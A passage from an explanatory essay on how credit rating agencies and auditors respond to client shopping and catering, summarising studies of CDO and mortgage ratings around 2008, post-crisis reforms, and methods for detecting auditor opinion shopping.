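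The main weakness of the test is that Fitch did not choose its industries at random. It may have grown fastest where borrowing was booming and companies were becoming safer. Becker and Milbourn compared its market share with five measures of borrowing, rating activity and profitability, in the same year and in nearby years. Only one of 25 estimates showed even a weak relationship, which is no more than chance would produce. Fitch might also have grown faster in industries where defaults were hard to predict, but accounting figures predicted default no worse in the industries where its share was high. Individual bonds with a Fitch rating tended to have lower grades from Moody's and S&P, which would hide any inflation of ratings rather than create it.

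The estimate depends on what the researchers control for. The same increase in Fitch's share goes with a rise in ratings of 0.34 of a notch when they control for nothing, 0.19 when they allow for differences between industries and years, and 0.11 when they follow the same companies over time and account for their finances. The last estimate is only marginally significant. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) found no relationship between Fitch's share and ratings after controlling for unobserved industry effects. Whether Fitch's growth inflated other agencies' ratings is therefore still in dispute.

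Even if competition made credit ratings worse, it need not have the same effect on the work of other experts. Becker and Milbourn cite Hong and Kacperczyk, who found that competition improved stock analysts' forecasts. These analysts are not paid by the companies they study, and events soon show whether their forecasts were right, while it may take ten years or more to learn that a bond rating was wrong.

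### Telling selection from catering

Comparing securities that have one AAA rating with those that have two can help separate the mechanisms. If agencies keep to their standards and issuers merely choose among them, a security with two AAA ratings has met the standards of two agencies and, as Griffin and colleagues point out, should perform better than a security with only one. If the agencies are catering to issuers, the second rating is no evidence of quality, and securities with two ratings should perform no better.

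In Sangiorgi and Spatt's example, projects with two honest high ratings fail about 2 percent of the time, while those showing a single high rating fail 29 percent of the time. If one agency copies the other's high rating, the failure rate for projects with two high ratings rises to 14 percent, the same as for projects with one honest high rating and nothing hidden.

However, the lack of an advantage does not prove catering. Two honest agencies that use the same faulty data will make the same mistakes, so the second rating will add little. Issuers may also seek two ratings mainly for deals that are riskier in ways the grade doesn't capture.

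Comparing an agency's final rating with the result of its own model gives better evidence. An agency that caters to its clients is likely to depart from its model most when a competitor's assumptions are more generous, and the securities it favoured are likely to do worse later. Griffin and colleagues could check this for CDOs because they had the assumptions that Moody's and S&P each used for the same deals.

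## Ratings of mortgage securities and CDOs around 2008

In 2007 and 2008, rating agencies downgraded tens of thousands of structured securities, many of which they had rated AAA a year or two earlier. Economists have searched these failed ratings for signs of selection and catering. A simpler possible explanation is that the agencies all misjudged the American housing market and would have done so even without pressure from clients.

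### The scale of the downgrades

*The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) uses Moody's records of the structured securities it had rated since the early 1980s. Moody's made 986 downgrades in 2006, 8,109 in 2007 and 36,880 in 2008 up to late September. Nearly a third of the tranches it downgraded in 2007 and 2008 had been rated AAA.

The cuts were also unusually deep. The average downgrade was 2.5 notches in 2006, 4.7 in 2007 and 5.6 in 2008. In 2002, the worst year for corporate bonds, Moody's downgraded 30 percent of them, but by only 1.8 notches on average. The 7 percent of structured tranches that it downgraded in 2007 fell much further. About 11 percent of the structured tranches that Moody's rated between 1983 and 2008 eventually dropped eight notches or more, which is enough to take an AAA security down to BBB. Issuers had sold 86 percent of these tranches in 2006 or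 later.

Securities backed by first mortgages and home equity loans accounted for more than 60 percent of the downgrades. The largest losses came from CDOs of asset-backed securities (ABS CDOs), which had bought tranches of other structured deals. By early 2009 banks and insurers had written off $520 billion, including $218 billion on ABS CDOs. Citigroup lost $34 billion on them and the insurer AIG $33 billion.

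### Securities with a single rating

If issuers were hiding unfavourable ratings, securities with only one published rating should have done worse than others. Benmelech and Dlugosz tested this on 30,499 tranches held by 534 ABS CDOs, comparing each tranche's rating at issue with its rating in January 2008.

Tranches with one rating were about 6 percentage points more likely to have been downgraded than those with several, after adjustment for differences in type and year of issue. Among tranches that began at AAA, the gap was about 14 points. Before adjustment, tranches with one rating had the lowest downgrade rate. Agencies had downgraded 13 percent of them, compared with 16 percent of those with two ratings and 22 percent of those with three.

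Tranches that only S&P had rated did worst. S&P's model for CDOs backed by corporate debt assumed that defaults in different industries were unrelated. A pool of loans to airlines, retailers and steelmakers looks very safe under that assumption, so the issuer can sell more of it as AAA. In December 2005, after updating its criteria, S&P put 35 tranches from 18 deals on a watch list. It was the only agency to have rated 14 of those deals. This comes close to pure selection, since issuers could take their deals to the agency whose published method suited them.

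However, shopping of this kind cannot explain the whole collapse. Only 6 percent of the tranches in the sample had a single rating, while 86 percent had two or three. Most of the securities that failed had satisfied at least two agencies.

### Two AAA ratings, worse results

Griffin and colleagues studied 2,790 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, with AAA tranches worth $1.8 trillion. Moody's and S&P had both rated 85 percent of this AAA debt by value. Where both agencies rated a tranche and at least one gave it AAA, both gave AAA to 96 percent of the debt.

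Investors demanded a yield about 0.05 percentage points higher on CDOs that only one of the two agencies had rated. In a smaller sample with better price data, the difference was 0.04 points. On a deal of average size, with $547 million of AAA debt lasting seven years, that difference was worth about $1.5 million to the issuer. A rating for such a deal cost about $500,000, according to a fee schedule that S&P prepared for the US Senate, so issuers had good reason to buy a second AAA rating.

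The second rating did not protect buyers. Griffin and colleagues counted how many CDOs later declared an "event of default", meaning that the deal had broken a condition in its prospectus, for example by failing to pay interest. The odds of this for CDOs rated by only one of the two agencies were 0.28 times the odds for CDOs rated by both, or 0.37 times after adjusting for the yield investors had demanded at the start.

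Selection among honest ratings would have made CDOs with two AAA ratings safer, so the result counts against selection as the only explanation. Catering does not fully fit the result either, because it gives no obvious reason for deals with two ratings to do worse. Griffin and colleagues suggest that issuers may have sought two ratings for their marginal deals, or sold deals with two ratings to less sophisticated investors.

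The pattern also depends on the period and the agency. Among earlier deals, CDOs with two ratings defaulted about as often as those with one, or slightly less often. They defaulted more often only among the deals of 2006 and 2007, when issuers sold most of the debt. After controlling for yields, CDOs rated only by Moody's did not differ significantly in later downgrades from those with both ratings. Only about a tenth of the sample had a single rating, so the comparison group is small.

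Benmelech and Dlugosz had found the opposite, that securities with one rating did worse. But they followed the tranches inside the CDOs, and their data stopped in January 2008, before most of the downgrades. Griffin and colleagues followed the CDOs' own AAA tranches until June 2010. When they repeated their test on ABS CDOs alone, they again found that deals with two ratings did worse.

### How two different models gave the same grade

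For 716 of the CDOs, Griffin and colleagues had the figures that both Moody's and S&P had put into their models. The two that mattered most were how likely each asset in the pool was to default and how strongly the defaults were correlated.

Correlation matters because the AAA tranche loses money only if many assets default together. Suppose a pool holds n equal loans. Each defaults with probability p, and any two defaults have correlation ρ. The variance of the share of loans that default is

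p(1 − p) × [1/n + ρ(n − 1)/n]

If 100 loans each have a 10 percent chance of default, on average 10 percent will default, whatever the correlation between defaults. The standard deviation is 3 percentage points if the correlation is 0, 7.3 if it is 0.05 and 9.9 if it is 0.10. If the lower tranches absorb losses until 20 percent of the loans have defaulted, defaults have to exceed the average by more than three standard deviations to reach the AAA tranche when the correlation is 0, but by only about one when it is 0.10. Adding more loans hardly helps when defaults are correlated, because it reduces only the part of the variance that doesn't come from the correlation.

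Moody's and S&P's default probabilities for the same CDO differed by 30 percent on average, and their correlations by 57 percent. The researchers ran both sets of figures through a close copy of S&P's model, and the size of the AAA tranche it allowed differed by an average of 6 percent of the whole deal. A junior tranche may make up only 2 to 5 percent of a CDO, so gaps of this size could decide whether a tranche earned AAA. Moody's figures were more lenient in 63 percent of cases.

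The agencies still nearly always gave AAA to the same tranches. This was possible because analysts could depart from the model, for instance if an experienced manager ran the CDO or the deal had extra protection against losses. Griffin and colleagues call this departure an adjustment. If the model supports an AAA tranche of 70 percent of the deal and the agency grants 80 percent, the adjustment is 10 percentage points.

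Each agency made a larger upward adjustment when the other agency's model allowed a larger AAA tranche. When Moody's model allowed an AAA tranche 10 points larger than S&P's did, S&P's adjustment was about 7 points larger. When S&P's model allowed the larger tranche by the same margin, Moody's adjustment was about 3.5 points larger. These estimates control for the type and year of the deal, the riskiness of its assets and the yield investors demanded.

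One innocent explanation for this is that S&P's analysts had useful information that their model left out and that Moody's figures happened to reflect. In that case, they should have moved toward Moody's result whether it was higher or lower than their own, and to some extent they did. When S&P's model was 10 points more generous than Moody's, S&P adjusted downward by about 4.

Griffin and colleagues offer another reason for these downward adjustments, which is that bankers seem to have designed most deals around Moody's model. The final AAA tranche was on average 6.5 points away from the size Moody's model gave and 8.4 points away from S&P's. Suppose a banker sets the AAA tranche at 80 percent because Moody's will accept it, while S&P's model would have allowed 85. S&P then appears to have cut 5 points, although the banker never asked for more. Moody's adjustments look more like catering,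 because in a comparison of the two agencies' assumptions alone, Moody's adjusted upward when S&P's were more lenient but did not adjust downward when they were stricter.

CDOs with larger adjustments were later downgraded more, which suggests that the adjustments did not reflect real information. A rise of one standard deviation in S&P's adjustment increased the odds of a deeper downgrade by S&P by 93 percent. For Moody's, the increase was 32 percent. Where S&P had initially judged the assets riskier than Moody's did, it later downgraded the CDO by more than Moody's did, as each agency moved back toward its original view after the deals were sold.

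The yields investors accepted bore no relation to the adjustments or to the disagreement over risk. Griffin and colleagues concluded that their results generally fit catering, though they could not rule out every other interpretation.

### Two departments of the same agency

In *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, Griffin and Tang compared two departments within one of the three big agencies. The ratings department dealt with the banks and rated new CDOs. The surveillance department monitored the same CDOs afterward and had less contact with clients. Both used the same model, but each calculated its own figures for the assets.

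The study covered 355 CDOs that had their first surveillance report within 180 days of being rated. The surveillance department's estimate of default correlation was on average about 15 percent higher than the ratings department's. In 37 percent of cases, it judged the assets at least one notch worse than the ratings department had, and in only 10 percent at least one notch better.

The average effect on estimated risk was modest. The loss that the AAA tranche had to be able to withstand rose by 1.6 percentage points, from an average of 32.5 percent of the pool. But many deals had no margin to absorb an increase, and by the surveillance department's figures, about a fifth of the CDOs had at least one AAA tranche that failed the agency's own test for AAA. The agency does not seem to have acted on these warnings.

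The surveillance department was also more accurate. The CDOs for which it raised the correlation most later suffered worse downgrades. CDOs often buy some of their assets after they are rated, which could explain a changing estimate, but the gap was just as clear for those that had already bought nearly all of their assets. The gap was also large before 2007, so the fall of the mortgage market did not cause it.

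Griffin and Tang later studied adjustments to the results of rating models in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012). As Griffin and colleagues summarise it, S&P's upward adjustments grew between 2004 and 2007, and CDOs with larger ones later performed worse. A small AAA tranche in the model's own results predicted the adjustments, while the quality of the CDO's manager and the surplus interest earned by its assets did not explain them. Benmelech and Dlugosz note that issuers typically sold 70 to 85 percent of a structured deal as AAA, so an agency whose model supported much less would have had to make a large adjustment to reach the usual share.

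### How bankers applied pressure

The former Moody's managers testified that bankers threatened to take deals elsewhere. Bankers also controlled what the agencies knew about each other's results. S&P did not discuss its results directly with Moody's, but a banker dealing with both could selectively tell one what the other had indicated. If a rating was still disappointing, the bank could pay a small fee to end the contract and keep the rating private. Griffin and colleagues describe this as the practice before the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US financial reform law.

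Some of the pressure came from inside the agencies. When the US Justice Department sued S&P in 2013, its complaint cited a July 2004 internal memorandum on how S&P set its criteria for structured finance. Under the memorandum, "Client Value Managers", who handled commercial relationships with clients, had a role in discussions of the criteria. S&P settled the case in 2015 for $1.375 billion, shared between the federal government and a group of states. Moody's settled similar claims in 2017 for about $864 million.

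If commercial staff can influence the rating criteria, an agency can cater to issuers without overriding its model. Comparing ratings with the model's results would then understate the catering, because the model would already be lenient.

### Favours to large and regular clients

Banks that brought many deals had more to threaten with. He, Qian and Strahan (2012) studied US mortgage-backed securities and found that large issuers received more favourable ratings, and that their securities later performed worse. Investors demanded higher yields from these issuers, so they were at least partly aware of the risk. Below the AAA level, yields were 7 to 9 percent higher on tranches with one rating than on those with three, and 11 percent higher where agencies disagreed than where they agreed. (These are percentages of the yield, not percentage points.)

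Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured Debt Ratings*, used a measure closer to the business relationship between an issuer and a rating agency. For each deal, they added up the value of all the securities the agency had rated for the same issuer in the year around it. The total for one issuer could differ a great deal between agencies. Between 1999 and 2011, for example, Bank of America gave S&P 76 percent more business than it gave Fitch, while Royal Bank of Scotland gave them equal amounts. Efing and Hau could therefore test whether an issuer received better ratings from the agency it used more.

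They also needed a single score for a deal with many tranches. They estimated how much extra yield investors typically demanded for each grade, then averaged these figures across the deal in proportion to the size of each tranche. In their estimates, an A tranche paid about 0.26 of a percentage point more than an AAA tranche, and a BBB tranche about 0.78 more. A deal with 80 percent AAA, 15 percent A and 5 percent BBB would therefore score

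0.80 × 0 + 0.15 × 0.26 + 0.05 × 0.78 ≈ 0.08

A lower score means better ratings. The average score in the sample was 0.10.

The sample contained 672 deals, 620 of them European, with 6,514 ratings from Moody's, S&P and Fitch. Efing and Hau allowed for the number of tranches, guarantees and other protections, late payments on the underlying loans, and lasting differences between issuers. An agency that received about four times as much business from an issuer gave that issuer's deals a score about 0.04 lower, which is roughly the effect of raising the whole A tranche to AAA in the example above.

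The rating favours were larger for complex deals with many tranches and for deals issued in the boom years of 2004 to 2006, as the theory of catering predicts. All three agencies granted them, and S&P and Fitch gave their main clients the largest ones.

This is good evidence that business and favourable ratings went together, but it does not fully separate catering from selection. An issuer may have brought more deals to an agency because its method already suited the issuer's loans, in which case ratings and business would rise together even if the agency never softened a rating.

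### The errors the agencies shared

These studies all find differences between deals, but they do not show that shopping or catering caused most of the losses. All the agencies' models also underestimated how many mortgages could fail at once.

CDOs that held mortgage tranches magnified this error. Suppose a CDO buys 100 BBB tranches, each from a different pool of mortgages, and each tranche loses everything if its pool loses more than 8 percent. If each pool has a 5 percent chance of this and the pools are independent, about five tranches will fail and the CDO's AAA investors will lose nothing. If house prices fall nationwide and every pool loses 10 percent, all 100 tranches fail and the AAA investors lose everything, even though their money was spread across 100 pools.

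The actual CDOs were even less diversified. On average, about 70 percent of the assets in the ABS CDOs that Benmelech and Dlugosz examined were mortgage or home equity securities, and another 19 percent were tranches of other CDOs, which were also concentrated in housing. About three quarters of the assets dated from 2005 and 2006. By September 2008, an index of A-rated mortgage securities from late 2006 had fallen below 9, on a scale where 100 is full value.

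In 2003 van Deventer and Imai warned that the models in use ignored how strongly all borrowers depend on the same economy. In 2004 Moody's introduced a new method for CDOs concentrated in mortgages, which it said was meant to capture the risk of many defaults at once. Arturo Cifuentes, a structured finance specialist, later told the US Senate that the new method's assumptions seemed looser than the old method's. He based this on a rough calculation and did not consider it conclusive.

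Unlike pressure alone, shared error among the agencies explains why so many securities failed at the same time, and why securities that two or three agencies had approved failed. In Benmelech and Dlugosz's sample, S&P and Moody's gave the same initial grade to about 70 percent of the tranches they both rated, and the correlation between their grades was 0.98.

Commercial mortgage securities, which are backed by loans on offices, shops and other business property, are a useful comparison. The same agencies rated them, and issuers paid for the ratings in the same way. Stanton and Wallace found that the lower tranches, which absorb losses before the top tranche, made up a shrinking share of these deals in the years up to 2007, and Cohen found some evidence of ratings shopping. Yet commercial mortgage securities, about 6 percent of structured issues, accounted for only 1 percent of the downgrades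 in 2007 and 2008. This suggests that lenient ratings did the most damage where the agencies had also misjudged the underlying loans. But the downgrade count stops in September 2008, so it doesn't reflect any later losses.

Shared error cannot explain why analysts approved larger AAA tranches than their models allowed, or why the CDOs with the largest adjustments suffered the worst downgrades. It also does not account for the findings of Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery (2010) that rating standards for residential mortgage securities declined from 2005 to mid-2007 and that the agencies failed to use simple information available to them.

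The two explanations also reinforce each other. If an agency's model makes some securities look too safe, issuers have an incentive to create more of them and bring them to that agency. A mistake that would have affected a few deals by chance then affects a large part of the market. Griffin and colleagues point out that each agency could have learned from its competitor's figures how uncertain its own correlation estimates were. But an agency worried about losing the deal had little reason to tighten its rating in response.

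None of these studies estimates how much of the losses each cause produced, but the size of the effects gives a rough guide. Differences between agencies, or between departments of one agency, typically changed the estimated risk or the size of the AAA tranche by a few percent of the deal, while many mortgage securities lost nearly all their value. The shared error about housing therefore probably caused most of the losses, and shopping and catering probably removed safety margins that might have saved some of the AAA tranches. Pressure may have contributed more if it also influenced the rating criteria.

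### After the crisis

Regulators in the United States and Europe changed the rules after 2008. A 2013 European Union regulation required issuers of structured securities to obtain at least two ratings. In *The Impact of Regulatory Changes on Rating Shopping and Rating Catering Behavior*, Karimov, Kara and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of both practices before and after the reforms. They used 12,469 tranches issued in seven European countries between 1998 and 2018, excluding the years 2008 to 2013 from the comparison.

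They inferred both practices from yields, taking a higher yield on tranches with few ratings as a sign that investors suspected shopping, and a higher yield on tranches with identical ratings as a sign that they suspected catering. Over the whole sample, the extra yield over the benchmark interest rate was about 14 percent lower on tranches with several ratings than on tranches with one, and roughly a quarter lower with three ratings than with two. It was about 15 percent higher when agencies agreed.

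After the reforms, investors no longer demanded higher yields when agencies agreed on a rating, which Karimov and colleagues take as a sign that investors worried less about catering. Agencies also agreed less often, with identical ratings falling from about 85 percent of cases in 2001–2007 to about 75 percent in 2014–2018. Signs of shopping remained, however, particularly for tranches with fewer published ratings, and buyers of AAA tranches still seemed to rely heavily on the grade.

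Yields reflect what investors feared, which may differ from what agencies did. Identical ratings are not clear evidence of catering, since two honest agencies will often agree about a simple, safe security. He, Qian and Strahan had found that American investors demanded higher yields when agencies disagreed, the reverse of the European pattern. Karimov and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the new rules from that of the lessons of the crisis.

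According to Karimov and colleagues, a smaller study of 622 US CDO tranches (Owlett and Yu, 2016) similarly found that catering diminished after the crisis while shopping persisted.

A rule that requires two ratings leaves room for shopping, because an issuer can ask three agencies and publish the best two. If the agencies are honest and make independent one-notch errors, as in the earlier example, the two published ratings are on average about 0.42 of a notch too high, compared with 0.56 when an issuer asks two agencies and publishes the higher rating.

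## What auditor switching shows

Audit clients cannot withhold an unwelcome report, so researchers have looked for opinion shopping by studying auditor changes and the opinions that follow. For almost twenty years, most concluded that opinion shopping did not work.

### The early puzzle

In a random sample of companies registered with the SEC, Chow and Rice (1982) found that companies changed auditors more often after a qualified opinion, as opinion shoppers would. But they did not systematically move to audit firms that had issued fewer qualified opinions, and limited evidence from later years suggested that switching did not bring them more clean opinions. *A note on audit qualifications and switches* (1992) reported similar results for Hong Kong companies between 1981 and 1988.

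Other American studies had similar results, according to *Auditor Switching for Opinion Shopping, and Subsequent Audit Quality and Audit Fee* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2014). Krishnan (1994) found that auditors had been stricter with clients that later left than with other clients. This gave those companies a motive to leave, but their opinions did not improve after they switched. Smith (1986) examined 139 changes that followed an unfavourable opinion and suspected opinion shopping in only five.

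These results were reassuring because they suggested either that companies were not shopping for opinions, or that they were and the new auditors refused to go along with it.

### Comparing the opinion received with the one avoided

Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, argued that the earlier studies had made the wrong comparison. A company deciding whether to change auditors compares the opinion it expects from a new auditor with the one it expects from its present auditor, rather than next year's opinion with last year's. Nobody sees the opinion that the auditor it did not choose would have given.

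Suppose 100 similar companies each face a 40 percent risk of a going-concern opinion if they stay with their auditor and a 25 percent risk if they switch. If all of them switch, about 25 receive the opinion instead of about 40, so switching prevents about 15. But if 25 of the companies also received one the year before, when business was better, a before-and-after comparison would wrongly suggest that switching had no effect.

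Comparing these companies with others that kept their auditors can also mislead, because the others may be healthier. If only 5 percent of them receive a warning, the companies that switched seem to have done badly, although they did better than they would have by staying.

Lennox estimated the missing opinion with a statistical model:

1. Fit a model that predicts unfavourable opinions from a company's finances, its previous opinion and whether it has a new auditor.
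2. Use the model to predict each company's risk twice, once as though it had stayed and once as though it had switched.
3. Subtract the risk under switching from the risk under staying. This gap is the measure of the incentive to shop. In the example it is 15 percentage points.
4. Test whether companies with a larger gap are more likely to switch, after allowing for other reasons to change auditors.

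Lennox applied this method to UK companies from 1988 to 1994. He found that they would have received unfavourable opinions more often if they had made the opposite choice about whether to switch auditors.

The result might have reflected British rules. US companies had to report a change of auditor promptly, along with any recent disagreement, while British companies did not have to notify the London Stock Exchange, so shopping should have been harder in the United States. Lennox (2002) ran the same test there in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* to see whether the rules or the method explained the difference.

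### American dismissals in the 1990s

The US data covered 1996 to 1998 and contained 18,445 cases in which a company kept its auditor and 828 in which the company dismissed its auditor. Lennox left out cases in which the auditor resigned, because opinion shopping is the client's decision. About 7 percent of the opinions were unfavourable, and nearly all of those were going-concern opinions.

His model gives each company a score and converts it into a probability using the normal distribution, so that a score of 0 means a 50 percent risk of an unfavourable opinion. In the version he used for his predictions, the score is

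score = 2.07 × U + 0.17 × N − 0.85 × (U × N) + a constant and the effects of the company's finances

U is 1 if last year's opinion was unfavourable and 0 otherwise. N is 1 if the company has a new auditor and 0 otherwise. U has a large weight because opinions tend to persist from year to year. A new auditor raises the score by 0.17 if last year's opinion was clean, but lowers it by 0.68 if last year's was unfavourable.

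Suppose a company has a 40 percent risk of an unfavourable opinion if it keeps its auditor. Switching reduces that risk to about 18 percent if its last opinion was unfavourable, but raises it to about 47 percent if its last opinion was clean. Lennox found that companies were more likely to dismiss their auditor the more switching would lower this risk, and the relationship was much too strong to be chance.

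He attributed 142 of the 828 dismissals, or 17 percent, to opinion shopping, because the model predicted a lower risk of an unfavourable opinion with the new auditor. These companies cut their risk by an average of 18 percentage points, while the other 686 raised theirs by an average of 1.7 points. Across all 828 dismissals, the average reduction was less than 2 points, which explains why earlier researchers, who looked at all changes together, found so little.

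The 17 percent figure is an imprecise measure of opinion shopping, however, because in this version of the model the effect of a new auditor changes sign only with last year's opinion. The 142 dismissals are therefore simply the ones that followed an unfavourable opinion. They include any company that changed auditors after such an opinion to save money. The count misses companies that had always received clean opinions, learned that their auditor was about to object, and hired a more agreeable one, which is the behaviour the SEC was most worried about.

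Lennox also found that these dismissals came later in the financial year than others, at a median of 28 days before year-end compared with 85. Companies may have been waiting until they were fairly sure what their auditor would conclude, or may have needed time to find a compliant replacement. A late change also gives the new auditor less time to discover problems. Lennox suggested that regulators could ban late changes. Troubled companies may do many things late, though, so the timing alone doesn't prove a motive.

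Audit committees also seem to have been suspicious of these dismissals. Among the 684 dismissals at companies with an audit committee, committees approved 38 percent of those Lennox classed as shopping and 65 percent of the others. A committee may not approve a dismissal because it objects or because nobody consults it. Committees met about as often in both groups, so Lennox concluded that they were objecting. Independent members, but not members with ties to management, were more likely to leave committees that had probably objected. They may have resigned in protest, or managers may have pushed them out. The data include only dismissals that went ahead, so they don't show how many the committees prevented.

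### After Sarbanes-Oxley

If managers had been driving opinion shopping, it should have declined once the Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave the choice of auditor to independent audit committees.

Choi and colleagues tested this on 30,333 annual observations of US companies from 2004 to 2012, with 2,524 changes of auditor. A simple comparison again showed almost no difference. Among companies with a going-concern opinion, 84 percent of those that kept their auditor received another such opinion the next year, compared with 82 percent of those that switched. Using Lennox's method, they found that companies still tended to switch when the model predicted a lower risk of a going-concern opinion from a different auditor. They classed 1,004 of the changes, or 40 percent, as opinion shopping.

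The rise from 17 to 40 percent does not mean that shopping became more common after the Act. Choi and colleagues included auditors who had resigned, and their model let the effect of a new auditor vary with every company characteristic, including size, debt and profitability. A company could count as a shopper even if it had never received a warning, and no matter how small the predicted advantage was. Only 83 of the 1,004 went from a going-concern opinion to a clean one.

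Choi and colleagues later published a version of the study that focused on companies in financial distress, *Opinion Shopping to Avoid a Going Concern Audit Opinion*. They estimated that 57 percent of these companies shopped, according to the American Accounting Association's press release, *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019). That figure includes companies that stayed with their auditor when the model predicted a higher risk elsewhere, even if they stayed out of habit. If every company chose by coin toss, about half would still pick the option with the lower predicted risk, so 57 percent is weak evidence that most were shopping.

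The Act's effect on shopping seems to have been temporary. Estimated shopping fell sharply between 2004 and 2006, then returned to its earlier level. The estimates all use one method, so the comparison over time is more informative than the percentages themselves.

Desai, Kidwell and colleagues (2024), in *Do publicly traded companies engage in opinion shopping*, returned to the question with 3,795 annual observations of distressed US companies from 2004 to 2015. They also concluded that companies shopped successfully, especially when they hired a firm outside the Big Four, the four largest audit firms. (The published table marks the Big Four result as statistically significant but prints a z-statistic of −0.22, which would be far from significant. One of the two is presumably a misprint.)

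Their results also show a weakness in the test. The shopping measure in this study is a weighted sum of last year's opinion and several company characteristics, such as size and profitability. The model of auditor changes already includes those characteristics, so the measure adds only last year's opinion. When Desai and colleagues replaced the measure with last year's opinion, the model's fit and the significance of the estimate were exactly the same. This part of the test therefore shows that companies tend to leave auditors who have given them a going-concern opinion, much as Chow and Rice had found with qualified opinions.

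The evidence that switching auditors helps has to come from the model of audit opinions, where the effect is modest. Based on estimates by Desai and colleagues, a company with average size and finances, a smaller audit firm and a going-concern opinion last year would reduce its risk of another such opinion from 40 percent to about 34 percent by switching.

Newton and colleagues adapted Lennox's method to auditors' opinions on internal control. They found that companies successfully shopped for clean opinions, mainly where audit firms competed strongly for clients. Among companies that dismissed their auditor, shopping was more likely when the dismissal came late in the year and competition was high. But Ettredge and colleagues (2011), whose work Desai and colleagues review, found that companies that dismissed their auditor after an adverse internal-control opinion were more often trying to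 improve their reporting by moving to a Big Four firm or an industry specialist.

### Lenient auditors and accurate ones

A company that lowers its risk of a warning by switching auditors may have found a more lenient auditor or a more accurate one. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 distressed companies will fail within a year. A strict auditor would warn 40 of those 50 and 300 of the 950 that will survive. A lenient auditor would warn 25 of the failing companies and 150 of the survivors. An accurate auditor would warn 40 and 150. Moving from the strict auditor to either of the others cuts the average risk of a warning from 34 percent to less than 20 percent. The lenient auditor misses 25 failures and the accurate one misses 10, but Lennox's measure does not capture that difference.

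Choi and colleagues call the harmless kind of shopping "switching for a different view" and the harmful kind "switching for impaired independence". To tell them apart, they measured accruals in companies' accounts after the switch. Accruals are the part of reported profit that the company has not yet received or paid in cash, such as sales to customers who still owe the money. Companies whose accruals are unusually large for their industry, sales and equipment may be manipulating their profits.

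Companies classed as shoppers had larger unexplained accruals than companies that changed auditors for other reasons, by nearly 5 percent of total assets. The shoppers were also more likely to restate their accounts later, and they paid their new auditors about 6 percent more. Choi and colleagues read the higher fee as a reward for leniency, but the auditors may have been charging for the risk of taking on troublesome clients. The researchers reply that auditors who did extra work because of that risk should have produced better accounts. However, auditors can charge for risk without doing extra work, so the fee is weaker evidence than the restatements.

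Missed failures are a more direct test. In the 2019 study, 142 companies filed for bankruptcy. According to the American Accounting Association, 45 percent of the shoppers among them had first received a clean opinion, compared with 19 percent of the others. Part of this gap probably comes from how the method sorts companies. It tends to rate staying as the more favourable option for companies with clean records, which are also the most likely to receive another clean opinion. But the published study found higher rates of missed failures and restatements among shoppers that had switched auditors, not among those that had stayed.

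The researchers suggest that a new auditor has more to lose if the client leaves, because it has not yet recovered the cost of learning the client's business. A client that goes to the trouble of switching may also be unusually determined. Audit firms that took on many such clients were mostly outside the Big Four, and their audits of other clients were poorer too. *Do Spanish Firms Change Auditor to Avoid a Qualified Audit Report?* also concluded that Spanish companies may avoid a qualified opinion by hiring a lower-quality auditor, though this worked less well for companies under stricter supervision.

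A new auditor may also miss problems without being lenient. Lennox (1998), in *Bankruptcy, Auditor Switching and Audit Failure*, found that changing auditors made audit reports in the UK less accurate, because the new auditor knew less about the company than the previous one. Managers could exploit that ignorance without pressuring anyone.

### Moves inside one audit firm

A client can also change who judges its accounts without changing audit firms. Enron's managers, for example, got Arthur Andersen to remove Carl Bass, a senior partner who had questioned some of their accounting, from work on the company. Outsiders rarely see such changes, but in China the partners in charge must sign the audit report. In *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2016) used those signatures to identify partner changes in a sample of 11,919 observations from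 1998 to 2012.

The researchers found that companies obtained better opinions by getting a different audit partner. When this worked, the new partner had a record of giving clean opinions more readily than the old one, and the company's reported earnings were of lower quality. Companies succeeded more often if they were economically important to the audit firm, and less often if the firm was a partnership rather than a corporation. Audit firms decide which partner to assign, so the results suggest that they gave in to valuable clients. The results may not apply outside China, which the researchers chose partly because auditors there faced little risk of lawsuits and many audit firms had weak quality controls.

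Chen and colleagues' study of companies in the United States that moved between offices of the same audit firm pointed instead to better information. The companies' preference for offices with few false alarms is weak evidence for this, because lenient offices also give few. Their low bankruptcy risk and better later earnings are stronger evidence. An earlier version of the study, *Same-Firm Audit Office Switches, Opinion Shopping and Earnings Quality*, found a stronger effect for larger offices, offices specialising in the client's industry, and moves within one metropolitan area.

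Lennox's method detected shopping in both countries, but the consequences differed. American offices of one firm share a reputation and face a high risk of lawsuits, so a client may find expertise more easily than leniency. The Chinese firms had less reason to resist clients seeking leniency. The contrast is only suggestive, because changing partners is different from changing offices, and the companies and periods also differed.

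### Shopping for an estimate

Most of these studies deal with the auditor's final opinion, but a company may want a new auditor to accept a particular figure in its accounts. Suppose a company buys a machine for $10 million, expects it to last five years and records a cost of $2 million a year. If it changes the estimate to ten years, the annual cost falls to $1 million and annual profit rises by $1 million, although the business hasn't changed. Such estimates are a matter of judgement, so a company has a fair chance of finding an auditor who will accept the one it wants.

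US companies must disclose significant changes in their accounting estimates and the effect on profit. *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?* (DeFond, Zhang and Zhao, 2018) used these disclosures to compare the three years before an auditor change with the three years after. The sample covered 1,528 companies and 1,809 auditor changes between 2004 and 2015.

Before the change, companies voluntarily revised an estimate in a way that raised profit in 2.0 percent of years. Afterwards the figure rose by 2.5 percentage points, more than doubling. As a check, the researchers repeated the test on revisions that managers had little reason to shop for, such as those that lowered profit or followed a legal settlement. These did not become more common.

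Companies that made profit-raising accounting changes after hiring a new auditor were more likely to correct overstated earnings later, and their shares did worse. They had often changed auditors in the last quarter of the year or after a disagreement. They also received fewer going-concern opinions, which suggests that the higher profits helped them avoid them.

This evidence shows what the company did under each auditor, with an exact dollar amount, so it doesn't depend on predicting an opinion that nobody saw. But it covers only a small part of what managers might want from an auditor, and more than 95 percent of company-years after a switch contained no such change. A new chief executive might also replace the auditor and revise the estimates at the same time, although the check on other changes makes a general review of the accounts a less likely explanation. The researchers could not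 tell whether the new auditors knowingly accepted poor estimates or were fooled by them.

### What the model cannot see

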